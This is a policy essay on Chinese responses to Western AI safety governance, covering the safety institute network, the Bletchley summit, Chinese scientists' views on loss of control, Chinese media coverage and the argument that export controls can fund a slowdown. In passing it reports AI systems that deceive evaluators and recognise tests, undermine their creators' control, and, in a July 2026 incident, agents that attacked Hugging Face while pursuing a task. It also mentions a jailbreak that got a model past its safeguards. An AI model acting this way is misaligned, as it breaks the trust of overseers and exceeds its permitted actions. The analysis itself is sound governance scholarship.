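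Gao describes a network with a core circle of countries that would work closely together on high-risk AI and an outer circle that would face stricter checks before getting access to technology. The network might also grade models by risk and set safety and transparency requirements for each grade. Western countries would gain from this, because their models would become more transparent and their governments would look strict. Other countries would have to go through more procedures before they could develop or use frontier AI, and might eventually have to choose between following the network's rules and developing AI on their own.

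Membership matters because sensible precautions can put outsiders at a disadvantage even if nobody intends it. Suppose that ten governments, including the United States but not China, agree on a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon. They keep the questions secret so that nobody can train a model to pass, and they let only their own institutes run the test. An American company could then take the test at home and sell in all ten markets, while a Chinese company would have to hand its model to a foreign government or stay out of those markets.

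CSIS described the same mechanism from the members' perspective. The think tank recommended the network partly because common definitions would lower the trade barrier a company faces when it must prove its product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions. Both accounts can be right, since a common standard makes trade cheaper for those who share it and puts everyone else at a relative disadvantage.

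Gao's account does not show how companies would be compelled to pass the tests. A test keeps a company out only if a government makes passing it a condition of doing business, and the network cannot do that. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) notes that the network does not even set standards. CSIS, a Washington think tank, found that the European Union was the only member planning to give its representative a regulatory role, so a barrier was most likely to appear there. CSIS also saw this risk, and worried about European rules for much the same reason that Gao worried about Western ones. Almost all the developers bound by the European rules would be American, so CSIS wanted the US government to have a seat beside the EU's AI Office.

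Gao offers little evidence that the process had begun and hedges most of the predictions with "may". The brief cites an academic article on risk-based regulation in the EU's AI market for its claim that grading would burden outsiders. All nineteen of the brief's references are in English and eleven come from Washington think tanks, so Gao relied largely on what Westerners had published about their own plans.

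### Who should grade the risks

China's government had objected to closed groups a year earlier. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries" from developing AI. It also opposes barriers and disruption of the AI supply chain "through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

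The same document calls for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and says that AI must always remain under human control. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* observed that the Initiative mirrors British and American proposals for evaluating models. So the Chinese government did not object to grading models by risk, which Gao would later describe as a hurdle. It wanted more countries to have a say in the grading. The Initiative asks for a greater voice for developing countries and supports talks within the United Nations on a new international institution to govern AI.

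Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) noted the timing and described the line about coercive measures as an apparent reference to those controls. Governments seldom draft such texts overnight, so the new rules probably did not prompt the line, though the original controls of October 2022 could have.

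In the same month, Lu Chuanying and colleagues (2023) made the accusation in more detail in *建构人工智能发展的国际规则*, a report from a think tank under the Shanghai city government. They accuse the United States, Britain and the Netherlands of trying to monopolise AI rule-making. They list the groupings through which Washington promotes its preferences, including NATO, the AUKUS pact with Britain and Australia, and a trade and technology council with the EU. They say Washington listens selectively to a "small circle" (小圈子) of partners who agree with it, takes their agreement as proof that it is right, and then tries to spread the circle's views to everyone else.

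They criticize the summit that Britain was about to hold just as harshly. They write that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had inadvertently revealed its real purpose, to secure "joint leadership" with the United States in future technologies. They thought he also wanted an international AI regulator in London, which would give Britain discourse power over the rules.

Yet Lu and colleagues call the safety risks of AI a challenge humanity must face together. They want tests for dangerous capabilities, and they urge China to set up dialogues on AI safety and stability with the United States and Britain. They also want China to propose its own scheme and compete for the leading role (主导权) in writing international rules, which is close to what they accuse Britain of wanting. That aim is not sinister, since governments generally prefer rules they have helped to write, but it makes the complaint partly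 a rival bid for the leading role. It is fairer to judge the complaint by how Western governments actually treated China.

### The invitation to Bletchley

Britain initially gave critics grounds for this complaint by suggesting that only "like-minded" governments be invited to its AI summit, according to China Daily's editorial of 18 September, *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023). Britain later proposed having China present "in some capacity", a position the editorial blamed on American objections. The newspaper called it ludicrous for Chinese delegates to wait while others made the decisions, and warned that the summit would let a "US-led club" impose its rules. It asked Sunak to invite China as a full participant.

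He also came under pressure to exclude China. His predecessor Liz Truss urged him to withdraw the invitation. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* quotes her letter, in which she wrote that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control" and cited Britain's removal of Huawei from its 5G networks as the right precedent. Some American officials reportedly opposed including China too.

The UK government invited China anyway, citing public safety rather than diplomacy. In a written answer on 17 October, the science department argued that Britain could not protect its own public from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech" (UK Parliament, *China: National Security*, 2023). Washington tightened its chip controls on the same day, so the two allies were hardly following one plan. Nine days later, Sunak defended the decision in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), saying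 there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading powers.

Some Western specialists had a more tactical argument for inviting China. GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* records a discussion among experts before the summit. Several thought that China's AI policy might be open to influence only for a short time, and that Beijing would be more likely to reject principles that Western states had begun drafting without it. One participant opposed inviting China. In effect, the majority accepted much of the Chinese complaint, since they assumed that countries resent rules they had no part in writing.

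Chinese commentators treated Britain's invitation to its AI summit as recognition of China's importance, but still complained of exclusion. In Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023), Shen Yi of Fudan University said the summit might lose all its significance if China stayed away. Qin An, an expert at the China Society of Police Law, cited a Guardian report that Sunak might bar Chinese officials from half of the summit. If true, he said, this showed so-called like-minded countries following the American approach of forming a "small circle".

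China did take part in most of the summit. On the first day a Chinese vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, shared the opening stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Henshall and Gordon (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, report that he asserted every nation's right to develop AI, an allusion to the chip controls. According to a commentary in the South China Morning Post, Chinese officials attended on both days but were not invited to one public meeting, on AI's safety and security risks. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) reports that Wu attended the closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, though nobody acknowledged this publicly at the time.

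This was less than the full participation China Daily had demanded, but far from the exclusion it had predicted. The British seem to have been willing to have a Chinese official in the room with the leaders but reluctant to let people see him there, which would have suited a prime minister facing critics like Truss. The secrecy also meant that the Chinese public could not see how far Britain had gone to include their government.

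### The network's ten members

The complaint has more force against the network of institutes than against the summit. At Bletchley, China and the other signatories of the declaration promised to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". Chatham House had thought Britain would probably invite China into a new global research body. Six months after Bletchley, Raimondo launched a network without China, made up of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

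No government has explained China's absence in full. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) says the back story "remains unclear" and lists the explanations that observers offered in private. Chinese officials may have been slow to create an unfamiliar kind of body, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Beijing may have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited.

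The usual reply to the complaint is that China had no institute to send, which was true in November 2024. Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, add that this absence caused difficulty for foreign institutes, which had to work out for themselves which Chinese organisations mattered. Beijing and Shanghai had each set up a local body that hoped to become the national institute.

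But Elmgren and Guest also point out that the organisers invited Kenya and Australia, which had no institutes either. Kenya, like China, had not signed the Seoul statement that founded the network, so a missing signature cannot have been the obstacle. The reply explains why nobody knew whom to invite from China, but not why the organisers didn't solve that problem for China as they had for the other two countries.

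The exclusion was not complete. Raimondo said in September 2024 that officials were still working out which scientists might come, and individual Chinese experts joined some of the San Francisco meetings. Once CnAISDA existed, the lack of a Chinese counterpart was no longer much of an excuse for excluding China, although DigiChina found it unclear who led the new body or how it would operate.

### What allies can share with China

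The better reply is that some of the institutes' work is too sensitive to share widely. Some safety tests measure whether a model can break into computer networks or help make weapons, and a government can learn from the results what attackers could do with it. Adan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggest that institutes might best share methods for such tests only where their governments already exchange intelligence. Techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities could also help a rival build stronger systems. The institutes also depended on companies to allow testing voluntarily, and companies might refuse if the institutes shared the results widely.

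These reasons also apply to countries other than China. Adan and colleagues advised against giving the whole network the early access to unreleased models that the British and American institutes had, partly because some members had weaker cybersecurity. Kenya and Australia would also have gone without that access. Withholding access from several of the network's own members looks more like ordinary caution than a policy aimed at Beijing.

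However, the secrecy argument applies to only part of the network's work. Adan and colleagues list information that institutes could share at very low risk, including which models to test and what to test them for, testing software, and the definition of an AI incident. Those are the common standards that worried Gao. A government can reasonably refuse to show China the results of a cyberattack test, but it needs another reason to exclude China from a discussion of how to define an incident.

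Adan and colleagues drew much the same conclusion. They proposed core members with full voting rights, associate members with access to selected resources, and observers who would join particular projects. China could be an associate, or Chinese laboratories and scholars could be observers. The proposal closely resembles the two circles in the Tsinghua brief, published the same month. Gao feared the outer circle would keep countries down, while Adan and colleagues proposed theirs to let China in when Washington might otherwise refuse altogether. Both descriptions could be accurate, because an associate would influence the discussion but have no vote on its outcome.

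### The blacklisting of the Beijing Academy

In March 2025, the US Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The academy is one of the eight institutions that CnAISDA named as its constituents. China had launched CnAISDA a month earlier and put it forward as its partner for talks on safety. The academy's chairman, Huang Tiejun, has written about the dangers of advanced AI for years and, according to Elmgren and Guest, has predicted that physical control will be "impossible" once AI surpasses human cognition and perception.

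The Wire China, a business magazine, judged that the listing would make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks. The legal effect is limited, because the list restricts exports but does not forbid scientists to meet the academy's staff or read its papers. Joint testing is more awkward, because it may involve sending software or technical data that the export rules cover, and a cautious university or company may avoid the academy altogether. It is unknown how much contact was lost, and measuring it would require comparing joint papers, visits and tests before and after the listing.

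Even so, the listing is firmer evidence for the complaint than anything in the Tsinghua brief, because the American government restricted a Chinese participant in safety work. But it did so through export law, which does not depend on a network of safety institutes.

### What became of the network

In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from its name, as the American institute had already done with its own. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) lists the same ten members and announces that Britain will coordinate their work. CSIS had urged the United States to aim to lead the network and to commit enough resources to deserve that role. If Washington had regarded the network as an important instrument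 of dominance, it would probably have wanted to coordinate the work itself.

The network's work since then has been technical and rather modest. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) reports agreement that testers should state what they are testing for, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, and allow for different languages and cultures. The members had not agreed on what information testers should share. Later that year they met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, on matters such as choosing tests, making results comparable and keeping proper logs.

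The barriers that Gao predicted have not appeared in this work. The guidance is advice for independent testers, and the network has published it, so a laboratory in Shanghai can follow it as easily as one in London. The British accounts describe no test that a foreign model must pass before it can be sold, and no formal ranking of countries into circles.

Two details do fit the brief. The guidance builds most notably on a document from the American standards agency, NIST, so American drafts are shaping the common method. And UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a Canadian paper in favour of "selective disclosure", under which testers would publish their methods but hold back sensitive material, such as questions about biological weapons and ways of defeating a model's safeguards. A Chinese tester could then copy the method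 but not run the same test. An independent tester in Canada would face the same limit, however, since the purpose is to keep the material from anyone who might misuse it.

Gao might answer that two years is too short a trial. Technical advice often becomes law when a regulator needs a definition and borrows an existing one, and the European Union could still do this. It would be easy to recognise, because a company would have to meet the requirement to sell its model. China remains outside, and the British accounts do not mention it, either as an applicant or as a country that the members turned away.

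The division into camps has come faster than the barriers. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, reported in August that China's WAICO had grown from 29 members to 38 in its first month. Gao had also warned of "involution" (内卷), in which governments exhaust themselves with rival summits and overlapping declarations that change little. Gao was writing mainly about Western governments, but a new Chinese-led organisation also adds to the overlap.

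Stanciuc adds that Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. The letter would give them roughly the choice that Gao foresaw for countries outside the West, though the pressure would come from diplomats and would not depend on any safety test.

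## Chinese experts who hold that the risks are real and shared

A group of senior Chinese scientists and policy experts think frontier AI poses risks to every country, and see rivalry between China and the United States as a major obstacle to managing them. One of them is Fu Ying, the founding director of the Tsinghua centre that published Gao's brief. In September 2024, two months before Gao warned that shared safety tests could become barriers to outsiders, Fu signed a statement suggesting that countries might have to meet global safety standards to gain access to markets. Several members of the group also resent American restrictions, so they and the critics of containment are not opposing camps.

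### Why they fear loss of control

Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua University computer scientist who won the Turing Award, his field's highest honour, warned in June 2025 that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI is an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and its staff naturally chose quotations that support their case. Deception would undermine many other safeguards. Developers judge a model largely by its behaviour in tests, so a model that could recognise a test and behave well until it ended would pass. The tests would then fail for the most capable models, which most need testing.

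Zeng Yi, who studies brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is more worried about indifference. In a 2024 interview he said of superintelligence that "it will see humans as humans see ants". He had made the point more carefully in July 2023, when he told the UN Security Council that nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind, and that finding one might take decades. His argument assumes that someone will build a superintelligence, but not that it will be hostile. A sceptic could add that a lack of proof that it would be safe is not evidence that it would be dangerous. Zeng responds that people should not hurry to build a superintelligence, and he signed the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause.

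He made this case in an interview about superintelligence that People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published on 9 January 2026. The interview was prompted by a new open letter that called for a temporary ban on developing superintelligence. The English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), ends with advice to "slow down a bit" and make AI safe first, because a rush for quick results could end in irreversible disaster. It also assigns countries with advanced AI, which would include China as well as the United States, a greater responsibility for preventing reckless development. An opinion-page interview does not commit the party's leaders, but it shows that a slowdown was a respectable idea in Beijing eight months before Amodei proposed one. Global Times was therefore probably objecting less to the slowdown than to the restrictions that came with it.

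Xue Lan, a public policy scholar and dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua, argues that rival governments have a selfish reason to want each other's AI systems to be safe. In May 2025 he told Euronews (2025) that such governments "don't want nuclear blow-ups in opposing countries". A serious AI accident could also spread across borders. But a government can want its rival's reactors to be safe, and even share advice on safety, while refusing to sell that rival uranium. Xue's argument is therefore a good reason to exchange safety methods but not, by itself, a reason to lift controls on chips.

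These views extend beyond a few people who travel to Western conferences. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI that repeatedly improved itself could escape control, according to a *Special Edition* of the newsletter AI Safety in China. Yao, Zeng and Xue became leading figures in CnAISDA.

### The statements they signed

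The three have agreed to more specific proposals at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Yao convened the first, near Oxford in October 2023, with Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, and two Western computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Yao, Zeng and the other signatories of the meeting's statement warned of "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether". The full text is in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

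Xue and Fu joined them in signing a second statement in Beijing in March 2024, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It proposes five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
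- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents came close to the limit on cyberattacks, and whether it crossed that limit depends on how much harm it did. This shows how hard such rules would be to enforce even when everyone accepts them.

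The third meeting, held in Venice in September 2024, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). Its signatories, including Yao, Zeng and Fu, asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". They also praised the new AI safety institutes and urged governments to fund them properly, although the network linking them left China out.

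The later meetings dealt with more immediate dangers. Yao, Xue and Fu took part in the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, where participants concluded that some systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", according to FAR.AI's page on the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. In 2026 Yao and others signed a declaration in London that concentrated on misuse. They predicted that within a year people with little technical skill would gain some of the hacking abilities of states, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The declaration treats loss of control as a later challenge. Misuse is probably easier for Beijing and Washington to discuss, because neither wants criminals to have such tools and they need not agree about superintelligence first.

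The Beijing statement also suggests enforcing the red lines by denying countries access to global markets unless an international audit finds that their domestic rules meet common standards. Gao feared much the same mechanism, but imagined Western governments writing the tests by themselves. The Beijing signatories wanted multilateral institutions to run it, and China would presumably have a seat in those. Their signatures suggest that influential Chinese experts can accept safety rules with trade penalties if China helps to write them.

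The Chinese signatories may be sincere, or they may sign because it suits their government. Asking for rules that would burden their own side is some evidence of sincerity. The Oxford signatories wanted compulsory registration of powerful models, including open-source copies and modified versions. Chinese companies now publish many of the best models that anyone can download, so this rule would burden them heavily. Chinese business leaders, including Zhang Peng, head of the AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed the Beijing statement, but signing a non-binding statement requires little of them. According to the organisers, Chinese officials who met the scientists in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", which is encouraging but is not a commitment.

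The same people also work with Western scientists on research priorities. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists Yao, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin on the steering committee with Bengio and Russell.

### Rivalry as a danger in itself

Fu gives the clearest account of how this concern about AI fits with anger at Washington. She wrote *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025) after speaking alongside Bengio at an event during the Paris summit. According to Fu, people in China worry about AI safety mostly on two levels. One is the use of AI in fields such as finance and healthcare, where problems have already appeared. The other is the future risks of more advanced AI and the international cooperation needed to address them. She proposes geopolitical interference as a third.

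Interference makes the other two dangers harder to manage, though it is not itself something that AI does. Fu recalls telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that China and the United States could keep AI under control if they worked together, but that if they used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". She writes that AI has since advanced ever faster while relations between the two countries have worsened. She puts much of the blame on "consistent US efforts to block China's technological progress".

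Fu shares the grievance behind the containment reading but concludes that holding China back makes everyone less safe. Someone who accepted only the containment reading might ignore American warnings, whereas Fu's argument gives a reason to take them seriously and to drop the restrictions.

Her essay presents the restrictions as a cause of distrust without considering what American officials say they are responding to, and it offers no Chinese concession. Bengio thought bad actors could misuse open-source models, and she replies that openness helps people find and fix flaws sooner. That is true of many flaws, but nobody can take back a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Her position also suits Chinese companies, much as Amodei's suits Anthropic.

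Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, makes a more practical argument in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), written in May, shortly before a visit by President Trump. Xiao singles out the dangers of AI-assisted cyberattacks and of AI that helps small groups or even individuals misuse biology. Xiao also describes a danger that comes from distrust between governments. As AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, officials may struggle to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a badly run test, for example, the Chinese government would have to decide quickly whether to believe Washington's explanation, and the less the two sides had talked beforehand, the harder that would be.

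This is a strong argument for cooperation because it requires so little agreement. The two governments need only want to avoid a conflict that neither intended, even if they don't trust each other or believe in superintelligence. Xiao's proposals are similarly modest: channels for communicating about major incidents, joint discussions of testing, and confidence-building measures for military AI. Chinese and American experts have already discussed loss of control and the meaning of basic terms in "Track II" dialogues, where participants do not represent their governments. However, Xiao asks only Washington to change its thinking, and most of the American officials who would need persuading will want to know what Beijing would do differently.

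Dong Ting, also of the Tsinghua centre, addresses the lack of trust in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* by asking scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to work out together what evidence a developer should provide before releasing a system. Independent checkers would have to verify this evidence without seeing trade secrets or the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Dong admits that there would still be political arguments over where to place the red lines and where the test data came from. But if the checks worked, each side could rely on the other's safety claims without taking them on faith.

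### The same people on both sides

Four months after making the case for cooperation, Xiao was among the experts who told Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheap Chinese competitors. The two positions are compatible, since someone can believe both that AI might help terrorists make a biological weapon and that an American company is exploiting the fear of China. In May Xiao had already complained about "excessive securitisation" and about viewing AI governance in terms of "technological containment".

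Some Chinese experts who make the containment charge also support international cooperation. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published by Global Times on 16 September 2026, Chinese experts said that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. Amodei wanted a slowdown, and House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected one for fear of losing to China. If both positions count as containment, it is hard to think of an American policy on pacing that would count as evidence against the charge. Yet these experts also called for more coordination between major economies and for open, inclusive governance.

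Nearly everyone in the Chinese debate asks for cooperation, so readers can learn little about a speaker's beliefs from that request. They can learn more when a speaker describes how a system could fail and proposes a test or a limit to prevent it, as Yao and Zeng do. Global Times' experts that week mostly discussed American motives.

### Frontier risk in official documents

Chinese officials were talking about loss of control before the first AI safety summit. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that humanity must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments", as MIRI records. In September 2024 a Chinese cybersecurity standards committee published the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework. It listed familiar problems such as biased algorithms, but also the possibility that AI could acquire resources by itself,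 copy itself and try to take control from humans. The second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is guidance rather than law, but companies and regulators look to such documents for signs of future rules.

In July 2026 Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control". A week later, after the attack on Hugging Face, Qiushi's website published an article by Zhong Yan (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, roughly "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?" Zhong compares the OpenAI models to an exam candidate who climbs out of the exam room and searches the teacher's desk for the answers. Zhong explains that the models had no malice, but that a capable system pursuing one goal with enough tools may find routes its designers never imagined. Making each of its statements harmless does not ensure that hundreds of small actions will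 be safe together.

Zhong blames the accident partly on American policy, which Zhong thinks leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety. This is almost the opposite of the charge that Washington exaggerates AI's dangers. But Zhong ends by opposing the overextension of national security in AI, so both complaints appear in the same article.

The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote an essay on AI in September that shows how differently an official can understand the danger. It appeared in the internet regulator's magazine the day after Amodei's. According to a Chinese summary by the financial news service Gelonghui (2026), Chen named six risks:

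1. Hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to threaten China's political system.
2. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos could make cyberattacks cheaper and easier.
3. Foreign spies could use AI to collect secrets, and careless users could leak them.
4. Certain countries could use entity lists, technology controls and a monopoly over standards to hold back others, in the name of national security.
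5. Opaque algorithms and corrupted data could disrupt society and leave it unclear who is responsible.
6. AI could change the nature of war.

Chen's list of six risks includes cyberattacks but not loss of control, and Chen's concern about cyberattacks closely matches that of the London signatories. Chen also treats American export restrictions as an AI risk in their own right, alongside hacking and espionage. The word anquan makes this easier because it means both "safety" and "security". Chen's ministry exists to catch spies and protect the party's rule, so the list may reflect those duties more than any settled view of the technology. In the opening that Cowhig (2026) translated, Chen urges China to keep the initiative in developing AI, with security as "the baseline requirement".

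Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, discussed Chen's essay alongside China's reaction to Amodei. The headline goes further than the foreign ministry, whose spokesman had left the question of a slowdown open.

Two months later, an essay in Qiushi itself, published under the name Qing Yuan, went well beyond Chen's list. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance", 2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, systems might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. Yao and Zeng had been saying similar things for years, but the party's leading theory journal has much more political authority than a scientist's interview.

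The essay also repeats the familiar accusations that certain countries have overextended security, imposed round after round of export controls and formed exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. Qing Yuan argues that the resulting distrust has made it hard to cooperate on joint risk assessment and on controlling military AI, which is close to Fu's third level of concern. On 27 November the website of the party journal Qiushi carried a shorter version that kept the warning about human survival but left out these accusations of American containment. The editors may not have intended any change of emphasis, since this version reproduced only the first part of the essay.

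### Chinese doubts about the technology

Some Chinese experts doubt that the danger is as great as Yao and Zeng think. Zhu Songchun, a computer scientist at Peking University, has long argued that large language models are not a path to general intelligence. If Zhu is right, scaling up today's systems is unlikely to produce the superintelligence that worries Zeng. A Fudan University report questions the related assumption that AI develops continuously from narrow systems to general ones and then to superintelligence. Its criticism is mainly philosophical, and it does not deny that AI is risky.

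These doubts weaken forecasts of human extinction more than they weaken the case for precautions now. The models that attacked Hugging Face were able to do so without being superintelligent, because they were good at hacking and pursued their task too single-mindedly.

Zhong chose Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist of the American company Meta, to represent the view that fears of losing control are exaggerated. One article is weak evidence that such sceptics are rare in China, but it fits the wider debate. In the United States, people who think the dangers are imaginary often accuse AI companies of inventing them for profit. The main Chinese critics of Amodei usually accept that AI is dangerous and argue about who should bear the burden of making it safe. Chinese writers who see Western safety discourse as a tool of containment are therefore less likely to doubt the dangers than an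 American reader might expect.

### How Chinese media covered Western warnings

If the containment reading dominated Chinese opinion, one would expect Chinese media to treat Western essays on AI risk with suspicion. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), published in May, is the closest thing to a test of this. Its author, a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed any of four essays:

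- Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", which favours sustaining American dominance through a government-led AI project
- "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which discusses how states might deter each other from building superintelligence
- "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, which imagines a race between the United States and China
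- Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology", from January 2026, which describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat.

Critics could find plenty of material in all four. The author nevertheless describes the coverage as overwhelmingly serious and sympathetic. One popular technology account called Amodei "gentle and elegant". The author bases this description on the 85 percent of sources, about 52, that took no position on the essay they discussed. Those sources were neutral rather than sympathetic, and the article gives no separate figure for sources that agreed with the warnings.

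The coverage also left out a lot. Only 43 percent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays, with 60 percent doing so for "AI 2027" but just 18 percent for Amodei's essay. A Chinese financial news provider translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but omitted the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the party with "large state entities". The author thinks writers and editors probably censored themselves, since the original essays were freely available in China and some sources did discuss these passages.

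A reader who never learns that Amodei regards China's government as a threat has little reason to suspect that the essay is about containing China. The coverage shows that Chinese readers are interested in the dangers of advanced AI, but given these omissions, its neutral tone does not show that they considered and rejected that interpretation.

The sample has other limits. The article does not explain how its author found and chose the sources, so the percentages may not hold for Chinese media as a whole. Technology and finance outlets supplied most of the coverage, and the author found only two cases of state-affiliated outlets or institutions taking up the essays. Most sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, which is respectable but not large for a country with more than a billion internet users. View counts also do not measure what readers thought.

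The author concluded that China had no coherent state-led narrative about transformative AI. That was reasonable in May, but by mid-September Global Times, the state broadcaster and the science ministry's newspaper had all published versions of the containment charge. Amodei had also supported chip controls in his January essay, so his opinions had not changed much. But his September essay tied those controls to a slowdown, and it reached a Chinese press that was already alarmed. State newspapers also had more reason to respond to it than technology writers had to respond to a long essay about the future.

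Nobody seems to have measured how many Chinese people hold the containment reading, and the answer would depend heavily on how the question was worded. Chinese experts and officials who write about AI, including those who want to cooperate, very commonly believe that Washington uses security as an excuse to hold China back, but they rarely believe that AI's dangers are an American invention. The narrower claim that Americans use warnings about frontier AI to contain China is somewhere in between, and in 2026 it appeared most often in state media and in commentary on Anthropic. Repeating the AI Frontiers exercise for Amodei's September essay, with a published method for choosing sources, would show whether technology writers now make this claim too.

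## Western arguments for pursuing safety and export controls together

Amodei's Chinese critics see a contradiction between his calls for everyone to slow down and for nobody to sell China advanced chips. Amodei thinks the chip restrictions make a slowdown possible. Other Western authors would also pursue both, but would assign them to different people. A third group thinks that restricting China ruins the chance of a safety agreement.

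### How a lead could pay for a slowdown

Amodei supported chip controls before he supported slowing down. In his January 2025 essay "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", he argued that very powerful AI would need millions of chips and that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting them. His main worry then was military dominance. He told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek had joined the three to five American companies able to build models at or near the frontier, and that whether it stayed there would depend on how many chips it could get.

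Amodei saw little point in the pause others proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. Studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he thought current models could teach researchers a great deal. He wrote that a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, even if it delayed critical levels of AI ability by only a year or two.

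Amodei wrote that any slowdown among democracies would be "limited by the lead" their companies have over China. If American companies were six months ahead and dropped to half speed while Chinese companies kept their pace, the Chinese companies would catch up after twelve months. By then the Americans would have made six months' worth of progress, so they would have gained six extra months for safety work. A gentler or sharper slowdown would give the same total, because the extra time gained before the Chinese companies catch up always equals the lead.

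If restrictions also slow the Chinese companies by a quarter while the Americans stay at half speed, catching up takes 24 months, and the Americans gain 12 extra months instead of six. This is why Amodei's two requests belong together. If China is only three to six months behind, as Hu Xijin reported, the present lead is too short for the year or two that Amodei wants, and the restrictions would provide the rest. Much of the time for American caution would therefore come from slowing China's progress, which helps explain why Chinese readers dislike the arrangement.

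Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, makes the related argument that if Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will feel pushed to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The paper adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. Only three of the thirteen leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025. The US government's testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested.

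Those figures are good evidence that some Chinese models had weak safeguards, but not that American companies use a lead to be careful. The attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's models when American companies were ahead, and Amodei himself blames commercial incentives for a race to the bottom. OpenAI and Anthropic would still be racing each other if China had no AI industry. That is presumably why, in the second step of his plan, he asks companies in democracies to agree on common limits, with the government's help where competition law is an obstacle.

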